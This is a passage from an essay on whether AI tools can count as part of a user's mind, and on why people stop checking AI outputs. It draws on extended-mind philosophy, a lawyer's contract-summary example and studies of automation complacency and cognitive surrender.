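Another of Naeem's objections seems weaker to us. She argues that Clark's account does not really differ from Pritchard's, because Temp2 becomes aware of the evidence against the thermometer when it malfunctions. But Clark stipulates that Temp2 need never become aware of this evidence, and nothing in the story seems to rule this out.

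Naeem also describes an advanced AI system, based on Amazon's Alexa, in its owner's home, phone, watch and car. If exchanging information below awareness were enough for knowledge, the owner might know an enormous amount without taking any conscious part, and we would struggle to say where the owner ended and the system began. This resembles the earlier worry about people whose phones give them millions of beliefs, but it is worse for Clark because it concerns knowledge and not only belief.

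Naeem thinks people can use a tool seamlessly most of the time, as long as they have conscious access to how they are using it at crucial moments. She also questions whether Clark's dilemma needs such a drastic solution. Many mental processes don't produce knowledge, so the conditions for being part of the mind may differ from the conditions for providing knowledge. A tool might become part of someone's mind at once and only later become a source of knowledge. This alone doesn't answer Clark, who claims that the conditions exclude each other, not only that they differ. But Naeem also argues that the coupling conditions don't require wholly unconscious use. If she is right, the two sets of conditions are compatible.

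### Being part of the mind by degrees

Schwengerer (2020), in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, accepts that careful use conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's original coupling conditions and proposes replacing them. He compares two museum workers with poor memories who look up historical events on their phones. Gotto uses the first websites he finds and immediately repeats the information in conversation. Sgotto reads through the search results, judges which sites look trustworthy, and takes longer to answer. Under the original conditions, the web is part of Gotto's mind but not Sgotto's, even though Sgotto has better habits.

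Schwengerer thinks neither verdict captures how people use the web. He prefers Richard Heersmink's framework, in which a tool can be more or less integrated with its user along eight dimensions. These include how often the person uses the tool, how lasting the relationship is, how easy the tool is to use, and how far the person trusts it. Sgotto scores low on trust and not very high on ease, but he uses the web constantly and it lets him do things he couldn't do otherwise. The web can therefore be part of his thinking to a fair degree even though he is careful.

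In *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, Smart and Clowes (2021) doubt that high scores on other dimensions can make up for low trust. One such dimension is how well a tool suits the individual user. A search engine that tailors its results to Sgotto would score well on it, but those results may also be biased. Ease of use has a similar drawback, because people tend to judge easily processed information as true. The dilemma therefore recurs elsewhere, since some of the features that tie a tool closely to its user also put the user's knowledge at risk.

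Schwengerer's proposal still seems an improvement to us, but it softens the conflict between checking a tool and integrating it without removing that conflict. He admits that a careful user can't integrate the web to the fullest extent. He replaces Clark's either-or with a trade-off in which each increase in checking reduces integration somewhat.

Smart and Clowes suggest that people should first investigate which systems are reliable, and for which purposes, and can then accept the results automatically. They compare this to friendship, where we find out whether someone is trustworthy and afterwards don't monitor everything that person does. On this view, careful scrutiny helps create the coupled system but is not part of how it normally works.

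This would answer the dilemma if tools stayed the same, but they can change. The philosopher Michael Lynch reported in 2016 that Google had answered the question "What happened to the dinosaurs?" with a creationist text. When Smart and Clowes asked the same question in October 2020, they got a conventional answer about an extinction 65.5 million years ago. That change was an improvement, but they recognise that reliability could also decline, and call for periodic tests.

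They also asked Google ten history questions and found all ten answers correct, though they rightly say that ten is too few to generalise from. The lawyer's assistant can change without notice, so she would have to keep repeating her investigation and could never permanently leave the careful stage.

### Distrusting one's own memory

So far the replies have mostly accepted Clark's picture of memory as something people use without questioning it. Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man who doesn't fit this picture. Dotto is a normal human being, except that he never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always correct. If memory required automatic endorsement, Dotto would have no memory of these names, which seems absurd.

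In the discussion below the post, Aizawa sharpens the case by supposing that Dotto trusted his memory for faces until he read a scientific article that wrongly convinced him it was unreliable. It is hard to believe that reading the article removed those memories from his mind.

Chalmers replied that he and Clark never meant their conditions to be necessary. He said the conditions were features that made Otto such a clear case of belief, and that a case lacking too many of them is less clear. He added that by "endorse" they meant more or less "occurrently believe", that is, hold the belief at that moment. Another participant, Daniel Weiskopf, suggested that Dotto remembers the name but doesn't believe it is the person's name.

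Weiskopf's suggestion seems right to us. A memory that Dotto distrusts isn't a belief, but it is still a memory. Similarly, a lawyer who distrusts an assistant's summary doesn't believe it, but the assistant may still have been part of her thinking about the contract. The conflict between checking and the extended mind is therefore mainly a problem for the strong claim that a tool's contents are its user's beliefs.

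People without Dotto's peculiarity also distrust some of their memories. Inga might recall "53rd Street" and feel that she is mixing it up with another address. Clark's theory predicts this, since he says that the brain gives a high weight to only some of its memories. If Inga's brain monitors what she recalls, and her memory is still part of her mind, then monitoring can't be what excludes Otto's notebook from his mind.

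Gloria Andrada challenges the dilemma at the same point. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, report her view that the core functions of memory are to store information selectively and to retrieve it when the context requires it. A memory system can do both while its owner is aware of it and of how reliable it is. Otto could therefore know that he depends on a notebook, and have opinions about its reliability, while the notebook still functions as memory.

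This is a good answer to Clark's claim that awareness of the notebook's reliability makes it look like outside equipment. But it doesn't show that the notebook would still count as part of Otto's mind if he checked everything in it. If he telephoned the museum every time before believing an address, the notebook would only be a source of suggestions, however natural it felt to use.

### Does the tool have to go unnoticed?

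A wider dispute about transparency in use underlies Clark's dilemma. A tool is transparent when its user attends to the task and not to the tool, as a carpenter does when hammering. Michael Wheeler holds that a tool can be part of someone's mind only while it is transparent. If the tool breaks and the user starts to attend to it, the mind no longer extends beyond the body. Wheeler sees no problem with minds growing and shrinking in this way.

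Smart, Andrada and Clowes think he has the order of events wrong. If someone's pen breaks during a long multiplication on paper, it stops being part of the calculation because it no longer writes, and the person notices it for the same reason. They also point out that we can tell a piston is part of a car's engine without asking whether anything feels transparent to the car, so transparency can't be what generally makes something part of a mechanism. Clark and Chalmers had already said it doesn't matter that reading a notebook entry feels different from remembering. If that difference doesn't matter, it is unclear why a lack of transparency should.

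Facchin argues that inner and outer things should meet the same standard for being part of the mind. He borrows a story from Daniel Dennett, in which surgeons place Dennett's brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. Dennett can stand in front of the vat and look at his own brain. Because he is attending to it, it isn't transparent to him, but it is obviously still part of his mind. Facchin concludes that a notebook doesn't have to be transparent either.

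In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, a later paper than her thesis, Naeem defends the requirement by making it more precise. On her version, using a resource must not depend on attending to it. A cognitive scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor is attending to her brain, but she still thinks with it as effortlessly as ever, and her thinking doesn't depend on that attention. The same reply works for Dennett.

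Naeem also notes that, for lasting beliefs like Otto's, what counts is how he is disposed to use the notebook. Someone disposed to cycle to work may still take the bus now and then, and Otto can likewise be disposed to use his notebook transparently and still inspect it on occasion.

The outcome of this dispute has only a limited effect on our question. If transparency isn't required, a tool can still be part of the mind when the user notices it. If transparency is required in Naeem's sense, the user can still notice the tool and occasionally inspect it. Only Wheeler's version implies that the tool stops being part of the mind whenever the user attends to it, and even then it can become part of the mind again afterwards.

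Transparency is also a poor guide to whether people check. Someone struggling with a badly designed chatbot may be very aware of it and still believe every answer, while an experienced user may hardly notice the interface and still look up each figure in another source.

### Belief by default, open to correction

The trust condition seems to us to hold up best if it means that the user by default believes what the tool delivers, but remains open to correction. Otto believes the address when he reads it, without testing it first, but he would give it up if he found a car park there or if a friend told him that the museum had moved.

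This reading stays close to what Clark wrote. He said only that information should not usually be scrutinized. In the same passage, which Schwengerer quotes, he asked for it to be "more or less automatically endorsed", which also leaves room for exceptions. The reading may also describe how people treat their own thoughts. A participant in the discussion of Aizawa's post cites work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert on how people endorse ideas automatically and override that response only with effort.

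If the trust condition is understood this way, Otto doesn't face Clark's choice. The notebook looks like outside equipment only if Otto routinely scrutinizes it, and he can earn some credit for being right without doing so, because he would respond if something went wrong. His openness to correction doesn't guarantee knowledge, as Temp's case shows, but it removes the reason to think a trusted notebook could never provide any.

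A tool can count as part of the mind even if its user checks some of its output, but she has to take most of it on trust. If the lawyer compares 20 of her 1,000 monthly summaries with the contracts, the assistant can still meet the condition because she accepts the other 980 by default, but it couldn't if she compared all 1,000. There is no exact number of checks at which the assistant would stop meeting the condition, which fits Clark and Chalmers's view that belief of this kind is a matter of degree.

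The lawyer is disposed to respond to the 980 summaries she doesn't compare only if something looks wrong. A clause might seem odd, a client might complain, or an error in one of the 20 she does compare might make her doubt the rest. Otherwise, she will pass on a wrong summary as confidently as a right one.

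## Would the user notice a wrong answer without looking for one?

The lawyer accepts 980 summaries a month without checking them. Her main protection against errors in these is background monitoring, which means noticing a conflict without looking for one. This protects her clients only if wrong summaries usually conflict with something she can see.

### What background monitoring needs

The person needs a second source on the same matter, because the tool's output can't clash with anything if it is all she has. That source could be her eyesight, her memory, a colleague or a general idea of what is normal. Otto's eyesight is his second source when he reaches 53rd Street and finds a car park instead of the museum.

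The lawyer also needs a cue, something that appears more often with wrong outputs than with right ones. The clearest cue is open disagreement between two sources, but an odd phrase could also serve. Suppose 50 of her 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a certain stiff phrase appears in 40 per cent of both the faulty and the sound ones. She then sees it in 20 faulty summaries and 380 sound ones, so a summary with the phrase has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, the same as any other. If the phrase appeared in 80 per cent of the faulty summaries and 10 per cent of the sound ones, the chance would rise to about 30 per cent (40 out of 135), and the phrase would be a useful cue.

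The user needs feedback to learn which cues to heed. She has to find out that some past outputs were wrong while the lesson still applies, and she has to be able to trace the problem to the tool. Otto can recognise a car park without such feedback, but he needs it to learn which notebook entries to doubt next time.

The thermometer in Clark's example, which fails every Wednesday, meets all these requirements. The projects that Temp and his friends undertake give him evidence about the temperature that doesn't come from the thermometer. The bad readings come only on Wednesdays, so the day distinguishes them from the good ones. The projects that fail each Wednesday all depended on the thermometer. Temp2's brain could therefore plausibly learn to ignore the Wednesday readings without her noticing. The example shows, as Clark intended, that such learning is possible, but the conditions are unusually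 favourable.

The lawyer is in a much worse position to notice an error. She hasn't read the contract, so her second source is mostly her knowledge of what such contracts usually contain. A faulty summary has the same layout and confident prose as a sound one. If it omits a clause, she may learn of the omission only when a client tries to end the contract years later. Many omissions will never be discovered because nobody invokes the missing clause.

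Suppose the assistant omits an important clause from 50 of a lawyer's contract summaries each month, and the first dispute comes after two years. By then she has received 1,200 faulty summaries. She may still blame her own advice or the way the other side drafted the contract. If she does trace the loss to the summary, the assistant's maker has probably replaced the model that wrote it, so she has learned about a tool she no longer uses.

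### Lists that someone else had changed

People may miss a wrong answer even when they have a good second source to compare it with. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested people who had been given the correct information less than a minute earlier. In their first experiment, 72 students at the University of Waterloo heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. Afterwards they got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard, and rated how confident they were that each had been on the list. They did this four times, and during the last counting task a researcher secretly added a word at the top or in the middle of the file.

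All 72 students wrote down the added word, but their confidence in it varied with its position. Students who saw it in the middle gave it an average of 79 per cent, against 89 per cent for words they had actually heard. When it was at the top, the average was 46 per cent, and 17 of the 36 students in that group gave it zero. They may have copied out the file because they thought that was the task.

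However, when asked whether anything had stood out in the last list, 86 per cent of the middle group and 56 per cent of the top group showed no knowledge of the change. The researchers then told everyone that they might have added a word and asked which one it was. Only 28 per cent of the middle group and 53 per cent of the top group picked the right word, compared with about 5 per cent expected from guessing.

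A further experiment, with 120 students, dealt with the copying problem by asking about each word separately. With the file in front of them, the students accepted the added word about 78 per cent of the time. In a later test without the file, they accepted completely new words only 4 per cent of the time. So they could usually tell from memory alone that a word was new, but they usually missed a new word in their own file.

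The response times suggest that the students registered some difference between added and real words. Among students who accepted the middle word, those judging an added word took about 1.6 seconds on average and those judging a real one about 1.1. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference was less clear for words at the top of the list. If the difference is real, it bears on Clark's idea that the brain monitors its sources below awareness, because the students' brains may have treated the added word differently even though the students accepted it.

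Seeing the altered file also changed what the students remembered. In an experiment with 40 students, Risko and colleagues took the file away again and gave a surprise test. The students said the added word had been on the list 60 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent for words they had heard. In the larger experiment the figures were further apart, at just under 50 and 70 per cent. In both experiments, some students' memories now matched the altered file, which made those memories less useful for catching the error later.

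Relying on a file may weaken memory even when nobody tampers with the file. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that when people expected to keep their written lists but had to recall the words without them, they remembered fewer of the listed words and recalled more words that had never been on the list. A user who relies on such a tool may therefore be less able to notice its mistakes from memory.

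In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (2021), Pereira, Kelly and colleagues from the same laboratory tested what would make people notice more. They repeated the procedure with 32 students and then with two online samples of 160. In one of the online experiments, half the participants were told after the fourth list that the researchers had added a word to it. On the fifth list, the share who wrote down an added word fell from 78 to 41 per cent among these participants, and from 65 to 58 per cent among the others. The warning hardly affected their recall of real words, so it didn't simply make them doubt everything.

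In the other online experiment, half the participants were told beforehand that they wouldn't get their last list back, but then they did. They wrote down the added word 44 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people who had expected to have the list. This fits the idea that they had memorised the words more carefully and so could better check the list against their memory. Pereira and colleagues also mention another explanation, that the list's unexpected return made people suspicious.

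These results replicate the original finding, though not independently, since Risko worked on both. Even after the warning, only 58 per cent of participants could identify the word added to the fifth list, although 78 per cent believed there was one. People who have just learned of tampering are also probably looking for it, so their success is partly a result of checking.

The lawyer has more reason to care about mistakes than these participants did, and she can use meaning to spot them, since a strange clause stands out more in a contract than a strange word does in a list of unrelated words. But the participants had heard the correct words and typed them out themselves, while she has never seen the contract. We expect her to be better than they were at noticing absurd errors and worse at noticing plausible ones.

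### What readers notice in a model's answers

Studies of language models come closer to the lawyer's problem, because they measure whether people can tell good answers from bad ones by reading them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models are now old, so the size of the error may have changed, but the two measures are still useful.

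The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's. If a model is 60 per cent confident in an answer and its readers are 80 per cent confident, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap compares how well readers and models separate right answers from wrong ones. A reader can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 95 per cent of the lawyer's 1,000 summaries are sound and she is 95 per cent confident in each, her confidence is right on average. But it doesn't help her identify the 50 faulty summaries, as background monitoring requires.

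Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Readers were relying on a cue that did not help them spot wrong answers, like a stiff phrase that is equally common in faulty and sound summaries.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers says developers could train models to give explanations of this kind. We think this would help the lawyer, but only with errors where the model's confidence is low, because a wrong summary given with high confidence would carry no warning. Even a lawyer who heeds a warning is still relying on the tool and hasn't checked the summary.

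Fluency may also remove a cue that people get when they do the work themselves. A lawyer who struggles to summarise an obscure clause in a contract can take the difficulty as a sign that she may have misunderstood it. A generated summary of the same clause reads as smoothly as the rest. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that quick, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally trigger monitoring, especially for novices. The review collects other researchers' findings and doesn't test this mechanism itself, but it seems likely to us.

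People who work with a model may not notice when the joint work is going badly. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. If their estimates reflected how they judged each problem, they mistook an average of at least four wrong answers per person for right ones. A second study by the same team, with 452 people, gave similar results.

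Participants who knew more about AI were, if anything, less accurate about their own scores. The Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, also disappeared. This means that the better performers lost their usual advantage in judging themselves accurately.

A single total is limited evidence. People can overestimate a score out of general optimism, and an estimate made at the end doesn't show whether a particular answer looked odd at the time. As of October 2026, no other team seems to have directly replicated the result. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) builds a theory on it, but the values in its graphs are illustrative, not new data.

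*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closest to a contrary finding. In it, 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final test with six scored questions. Every group underestimated its score, by 0.93 of a question without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI help, and the groups did not differ significantly. People also had some sense of which of their answers were right. When the same person gave one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one about 75 per cent of the time without AI and 70 per cent with it. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the difference between the groups was again not significant.

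The two experiments don't contradict each other, because predicting a test score is a different task from judging work people have just done with AI. But the newer experiment gives us reason not to say that AI makes everyone overconfident. We still find it reasonable to make the narrower claim that people who have just solved problems with a model's help can miss many of the mistakes in the result.

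### Which errors clash with something

Clark's case of the calculator user with a rough estimate in mind shows background monitoring at its best, but even she would notice only errors larger than her estimate's margin. Say she is multiplying 48 by 21 and expects about 1,000. If she types 211 instead of 21, the display shows 10,128 and she will probably stop. If she types 49 instead of 48, it shows 1,029 instead of the correct 1,008, which is too close to her estimate to make her look again.

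The user also has to make the estimate herself. In Frankel's (2025) article *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, the researcher Michael Gerlich warns that people rely heavily on the first information they get, so even a critical reader may settle on something close to the model's answer. In the same article, Clark advises people to think about a subject before they turn to AI. This gives them something to compare the answer with, much as Pereira's participants apparently had when they expected to lose their lists.

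Experts can notice errors that other users would miss. Heersmink and his co-authors recognised an invented article about the extended mind because they knew the field, and a lawyer who has dealt with a supplier for years may know that it always insists on six months' notice. This depends on expertise in the subject, which may be why knowledge of AI helped the participants in the logic experiment so little. But even an expert's general knowledge doesn't cover the details of a document she hasn't read. The table gives our own estimate of how readily the lawyer would notice different errors in a summary.

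| Error in the summary | What it could clash with | Would she notice without looking? |
|---|---|---|
| A notice period of 900 days where the contract has 90 | Her knowledge of normal contracts | Very probably |
| An end date of 2027 in one paragraph and 2029 in another | The rest of the summary | Only if she reads both with some care |
| Nothing about how either side can end the contract | Her expectation that there is such a clause | Often |
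| A notice period of 60 days where the contract has 90 | Nothing she knows | No |
| No mention of an unusual penalty clause | Nothing she knows | No |
| A notice period of 90 days where the contract has 365 | Nothing, because 90 days is what she expects | No |

In the last case, her experience makes the error harder to notice. The wrong summary reassures her because it gives the kind of term she expects, while a correct one, with its notice period of 365 days, might have struck her as a mistake and sent her to the contract. A language model that has learned from many ordinary contracts may be prone to this kind of error, giving usual terms in place of the unusual ones that a client most needs to hear about.

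## Why do people stop checking a tool that is usually right?

A lawyer can find a plausible mistake in a tool's summary of a contract only by comparing the summary with the contract. People often check less as a tool improves, and the drop in checking can let through more errors than the improvement removes. Checking takes time that they could spend on something else, so checking less isn't necessarily careless.

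### How a better tool can let more errors through

Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its outputs that the person checks, and d the chance that checking a wrong output reveals the error. If the person is equally likely to check right and wrong outputs, they catch a share cd of the wrong ones. Undetected errors then make up a share e(1 − cd) of all outputs.

Suppose the lawyer's firm has enough staff to compare 900 of its 1,000 monthly summaries with the contracts. The assistant gets 10 per cent of summaries wrong, and staff catch 80 per cent of the errors in the summaries they compare. The firm then switches to an assistant that gets 4 per cent wrong. Staff now compare 200 summaries a month, and they read less closely because they seldom find anything, so they catch 60 per cent of the errors in those summaries.

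| | Wrong summaries | Wrong and checked | Caught | Undetected | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 100 | 90 | 72 | 28 | 300 |
| Better assistant, less checking | 40 | 8 | about 5 | about 35 | 67 |
| Better assistant, same checking as before | 40 | 36 | about 29 | about 11 | 300 |

The new assistant makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but about seven more errors a month reach clients because the share that gets through has more than tripled, from 28 to 88 per cent. If the staff had kept checking as they had before, only 11 errors a month would have got through. Now that they compare less carefully, they would have to check half of all summaries to keep the number at its earlier level of 28.

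An assistant with an error rate below 2.8 per cent lets through fewer than 28 errors in 1,000 even if nobody checks it. A drop in checking can therefore outweigh the improvement only if the new error rate is between 2.8 and 10 per cent.

The formula is also a simplification. If the staff mostly check summaries that look odd, they may check a larger share of the wrong ones than of the rest, and c should then be the share of wrong summaries they check. But d will be low for mistakes the staff tend to make themselves.

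### When it pays to stop

Seven more errors a month may be worth accepting, since the firm also saves about 233 hours of work. A check is worth making only if its expected gain exceeds its cost, k. It prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the check catches the error, so its expected gain is e·d·L, where L is the loss from an error that gets through.

Suppose a comparison takes 20 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an error takes about 1,000 minutes (roughly 17 hours) to put right. Checking then saves time on average when the error rate e is above 20/(0.8 × 1,000), or 2.5 per cent.

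If the assistant's error rate is just above 2.5 per cent, the firm should check every summary. Checking catches four-fifths of the errors, so about five in every 1,000 summaries contain an undetected error. If the error rate falls slightly, to 2.4 per cent, the firm should check nothing, and undetected errors rise to 24 in every 1,000 summaries, nearly five times as many.

The firm is still slightly better off. At an error rate of 2.5 per cent, it spends 2,000 units on checking and loses 500 to the five remaining errors, a total of 2,500. At 2.4 per cent, it doesn't check and loses 2,400. Had it kept checking, the total would have been 2,480. So a rise in undetected errors doesn't by itself show that anyone has made a bad decision.

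But the person who decides whether to check may not bear the whole loss. If the firm bears only a fifth of it and its clients bear the rest, L is 20 for the firm, and checking is worthwhile to the firm only when the error rate is above 12.5 per cent. The firm would then have no reason of its own to check even the old assistant, which gets one summary in ten wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the firm knows e, which it learns mainly by checking. Suppose the firm stops checking when the error rate is 2.4 per cent, and an update then raises the rate to 10 per cent. Without checks, it loses 10,000 units a month. Checking would cost 2,000, and the 20 errors it missed would cost another 2,000. The firm should start checking again at once, but no one is making the comparisons that would reveal the change. Each month without checks at the higher rate costs an extra 6,000 units, as much as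 the firm saves by not checking for 75 months at the old rate.

That comparison is harsh because at 2.4 per cent the firm gains very little by stopping its checks. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it would save 1,200 units a month, so one bad month would cancel the savings from five good ones. Either way, e·d·L leaves out part of a check's value. Besides possibly catching an error, a check provides evidence about how reliable the tool is now, and even a small random sample provides some of that evidence.

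### Four reasons for checking less

An outsider who saw the firm's comparisons fall from 900 a month to 200 couldn't tell why it had happened. At least four explanations would fit:

- The expected gain is low. The tool makes so few errors, or such cheap ones, that a check costs more than it saves.
- The staff are tired. They still mean to check, but each comparison takes more effort and catches less as the day goes on.
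- The volume has grown. With 100 hours a month, the staff can make 300 comparisons, which covers 30 per cent of 1,000 summaries but only 15 per cent of 2,000.
- Their confidence is misplaced. They think the error rate is 2 per cent when it is 4, so they stop although checking would still pay.

People can be justified in stopping when checking has little expected benefit. A heavy workload may leave them little choice, though someone usually decided how much work to send them. Fatigue and misplaced confidence lead people to check less, or less well, than they would want to if they saw the situation clearly. These causes should also respond to different remedies. A night's sleep should help tired staff but not overconfident ones. A colleague who found a mistake might change the overconfident staff's minds, but would not give anyone more time to check.

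### Rare errors are harder to see

In the example, a comparison caught fewer errors once errors became less common. Research on visual search gives some reason to expect this. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures, and people were surprisingly bad at finding targets that rarely appeared. The researchers were concerned about jobs such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms, where nearly every search finds nothing.

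Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, questioned how serious the problem was. They found that people who rarely see a target start to answer faster, and that many misses are hasty responses. People could catch such mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. On this account, people often see the target, but only after they have answered "no".

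Later work still reports the basic effect. In the conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. This suggests that people want more evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner when they don't see one.

The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

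Mitroff points out that a particular sign of cancer can be much rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, four per cent of the lawyer's summaries may be wrong, but perhaps only one in 1,000 omits a penalty clause, so she may hardly look for that mistake even when she compares a summary with the original.

We wouldn't apply the figures to contracts, however, because a contract, unlike a picture, has an order that a reader can follow clause by clause, and some of the items in the game may simply have been hard to recognise. The 60 per cent in the example is only an illustration. But the visual-search research suggests that counting checks isn't enough, because people who still check everything may be checking less thoroughly.

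This effect is closest to low expected gain, because people search less when they expect to find nothing. But they can do this without having worked out that a shorter search is worthwhile, and may do it even when missing something would be disastrous.

### Complacency before language models

Researchers studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. They call it automation complacency, which roughly means monitoring an automatic system less than one should. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

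Calling operators complacent implies that they check too little, so we need to know how much checking would have been worthwhile. We can't tell that from the number of checks alone, because an operator who rarely checks a very reliable system may be checking often enough. Competing tasks also affect how often people check, which suggests that at least some of what looks like excessive trust is a shortage of time or attention.

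Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) comes closest to testing the contract example. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications, gave some of them an AI system's recommendations, and randomly varied how good the recommendations were. Recruiters given better recommendations assessed the applications less accurately than those given worse ones. They also spent less time on the applications and more often simply accepted the recommended candidate.

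The experiment used an older kind of system that predicts who is suitable rather than generating text. It also doesn't show that every improvement backfires. Later evidence bears on it only indirectly. Margondai and colleagues conclude that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. They draw on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, but warn that most of these predate current language models and that the results vary greatly. It seems well supported that people can waste a good tool, but less certain how often a better tool makes the joint result worse.

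### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer to a problem they could have solved themselves. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a sum, but still directs the reasoning.

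The participants solved seven problems from a reasoning test in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each answer.

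People opened the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident overall than people working alone, at 77 per cent against 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

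The 80 per cent figure overstates the effect, because many of these people would have got the problem wrong anyway. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all the problems, including those people answered without opening the chatbot. If the chatbot did harm only when people opened it, they gave about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 times they consulted it and it was wrong (14.3/0.528 ≈ 27). Some of those who would have been wrong anyway may have checked the answer by working through the problem, but made the same tempting mistake.

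The experiment also differs from ordinary use of a tool that is usually right. Participants may have known from experience that chatbots do well on such puzzles, and nobody told them that this one had instructions to fail. They were in a similar position to the firm whose assistant gets worse after an update. They may have been reasonable to expect right answers at first, and without feedback they had little chance to learn that the chatbot was giving wrong ones. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because relying on a statistically better system can be the best choice.

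Two further experiments help to separate the causes. In one, with 485 people, those given only 30 seconds per problem followed the tool's wrong answers about as often as those without a time limit (72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent). But the limit made it harder to find the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, when the tool was wrong, people under time pressure rejected its answer and got the problem right in only about 6 per cent of cases. In another 14 per cent, they rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong.

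In the other experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but rejected 42 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

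The payment made mistakes more costly, and the feedback showed people that the chatbot could be wrong. Since the same people received both, we can't tell whether the others had checked too little because nothing was at stake or because they trusted the chatbot too much. Fatigue probably doesn't explain it, because there were only seven problems. Trust plays some part, since people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

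The result also depends less on the age of the model than the results of most chatbot experiments do, because the researchers decided when the model would be wrong. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on these puzzles, but people might respond to the remaining ones in the same way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has since applied the idea to schoolwork, and interprets a decline in what students learned from maths problems as surrender at a large scale. That is an inference from the pattern of results, and the decline could have other causes.

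### What people say about their own checking

Stakes and tasks vary much more at work than in an experiment with puzzles. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. The participants described 936 real tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each, for example by checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code.

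In the survey, people reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI for a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do it. This is consistent with both misplaced and justified confidence in the AI, because people should check less when a tool really is good at something. The survey can't distinguish the two because it didn't measure whether the outputs were right.

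People gave several reasons for not checking. They tended to rely on the AI for routine or low-stakes work, where checking has little expected gain. They mentioned time pressure, which comes from the volume of work, and sometimes felt that checking wasn't part of their job. Some didn't think of checking at all. Others found it hard to improve an answer on an unfamiliar subject, where checking would take more effort and catch fewer errors.

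These are reports of what people remember doing, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking. They also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may still have thought about it carefully. Similarly, records of approvals show that someone accepted an output, but not how much they thought about it.

### More code than reviewers can read

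Software companies keep unusually good records of checking. A programmer submits a change to a program as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

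The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that using AI had raised output by about 46%. Other methods gave smaller estimates.

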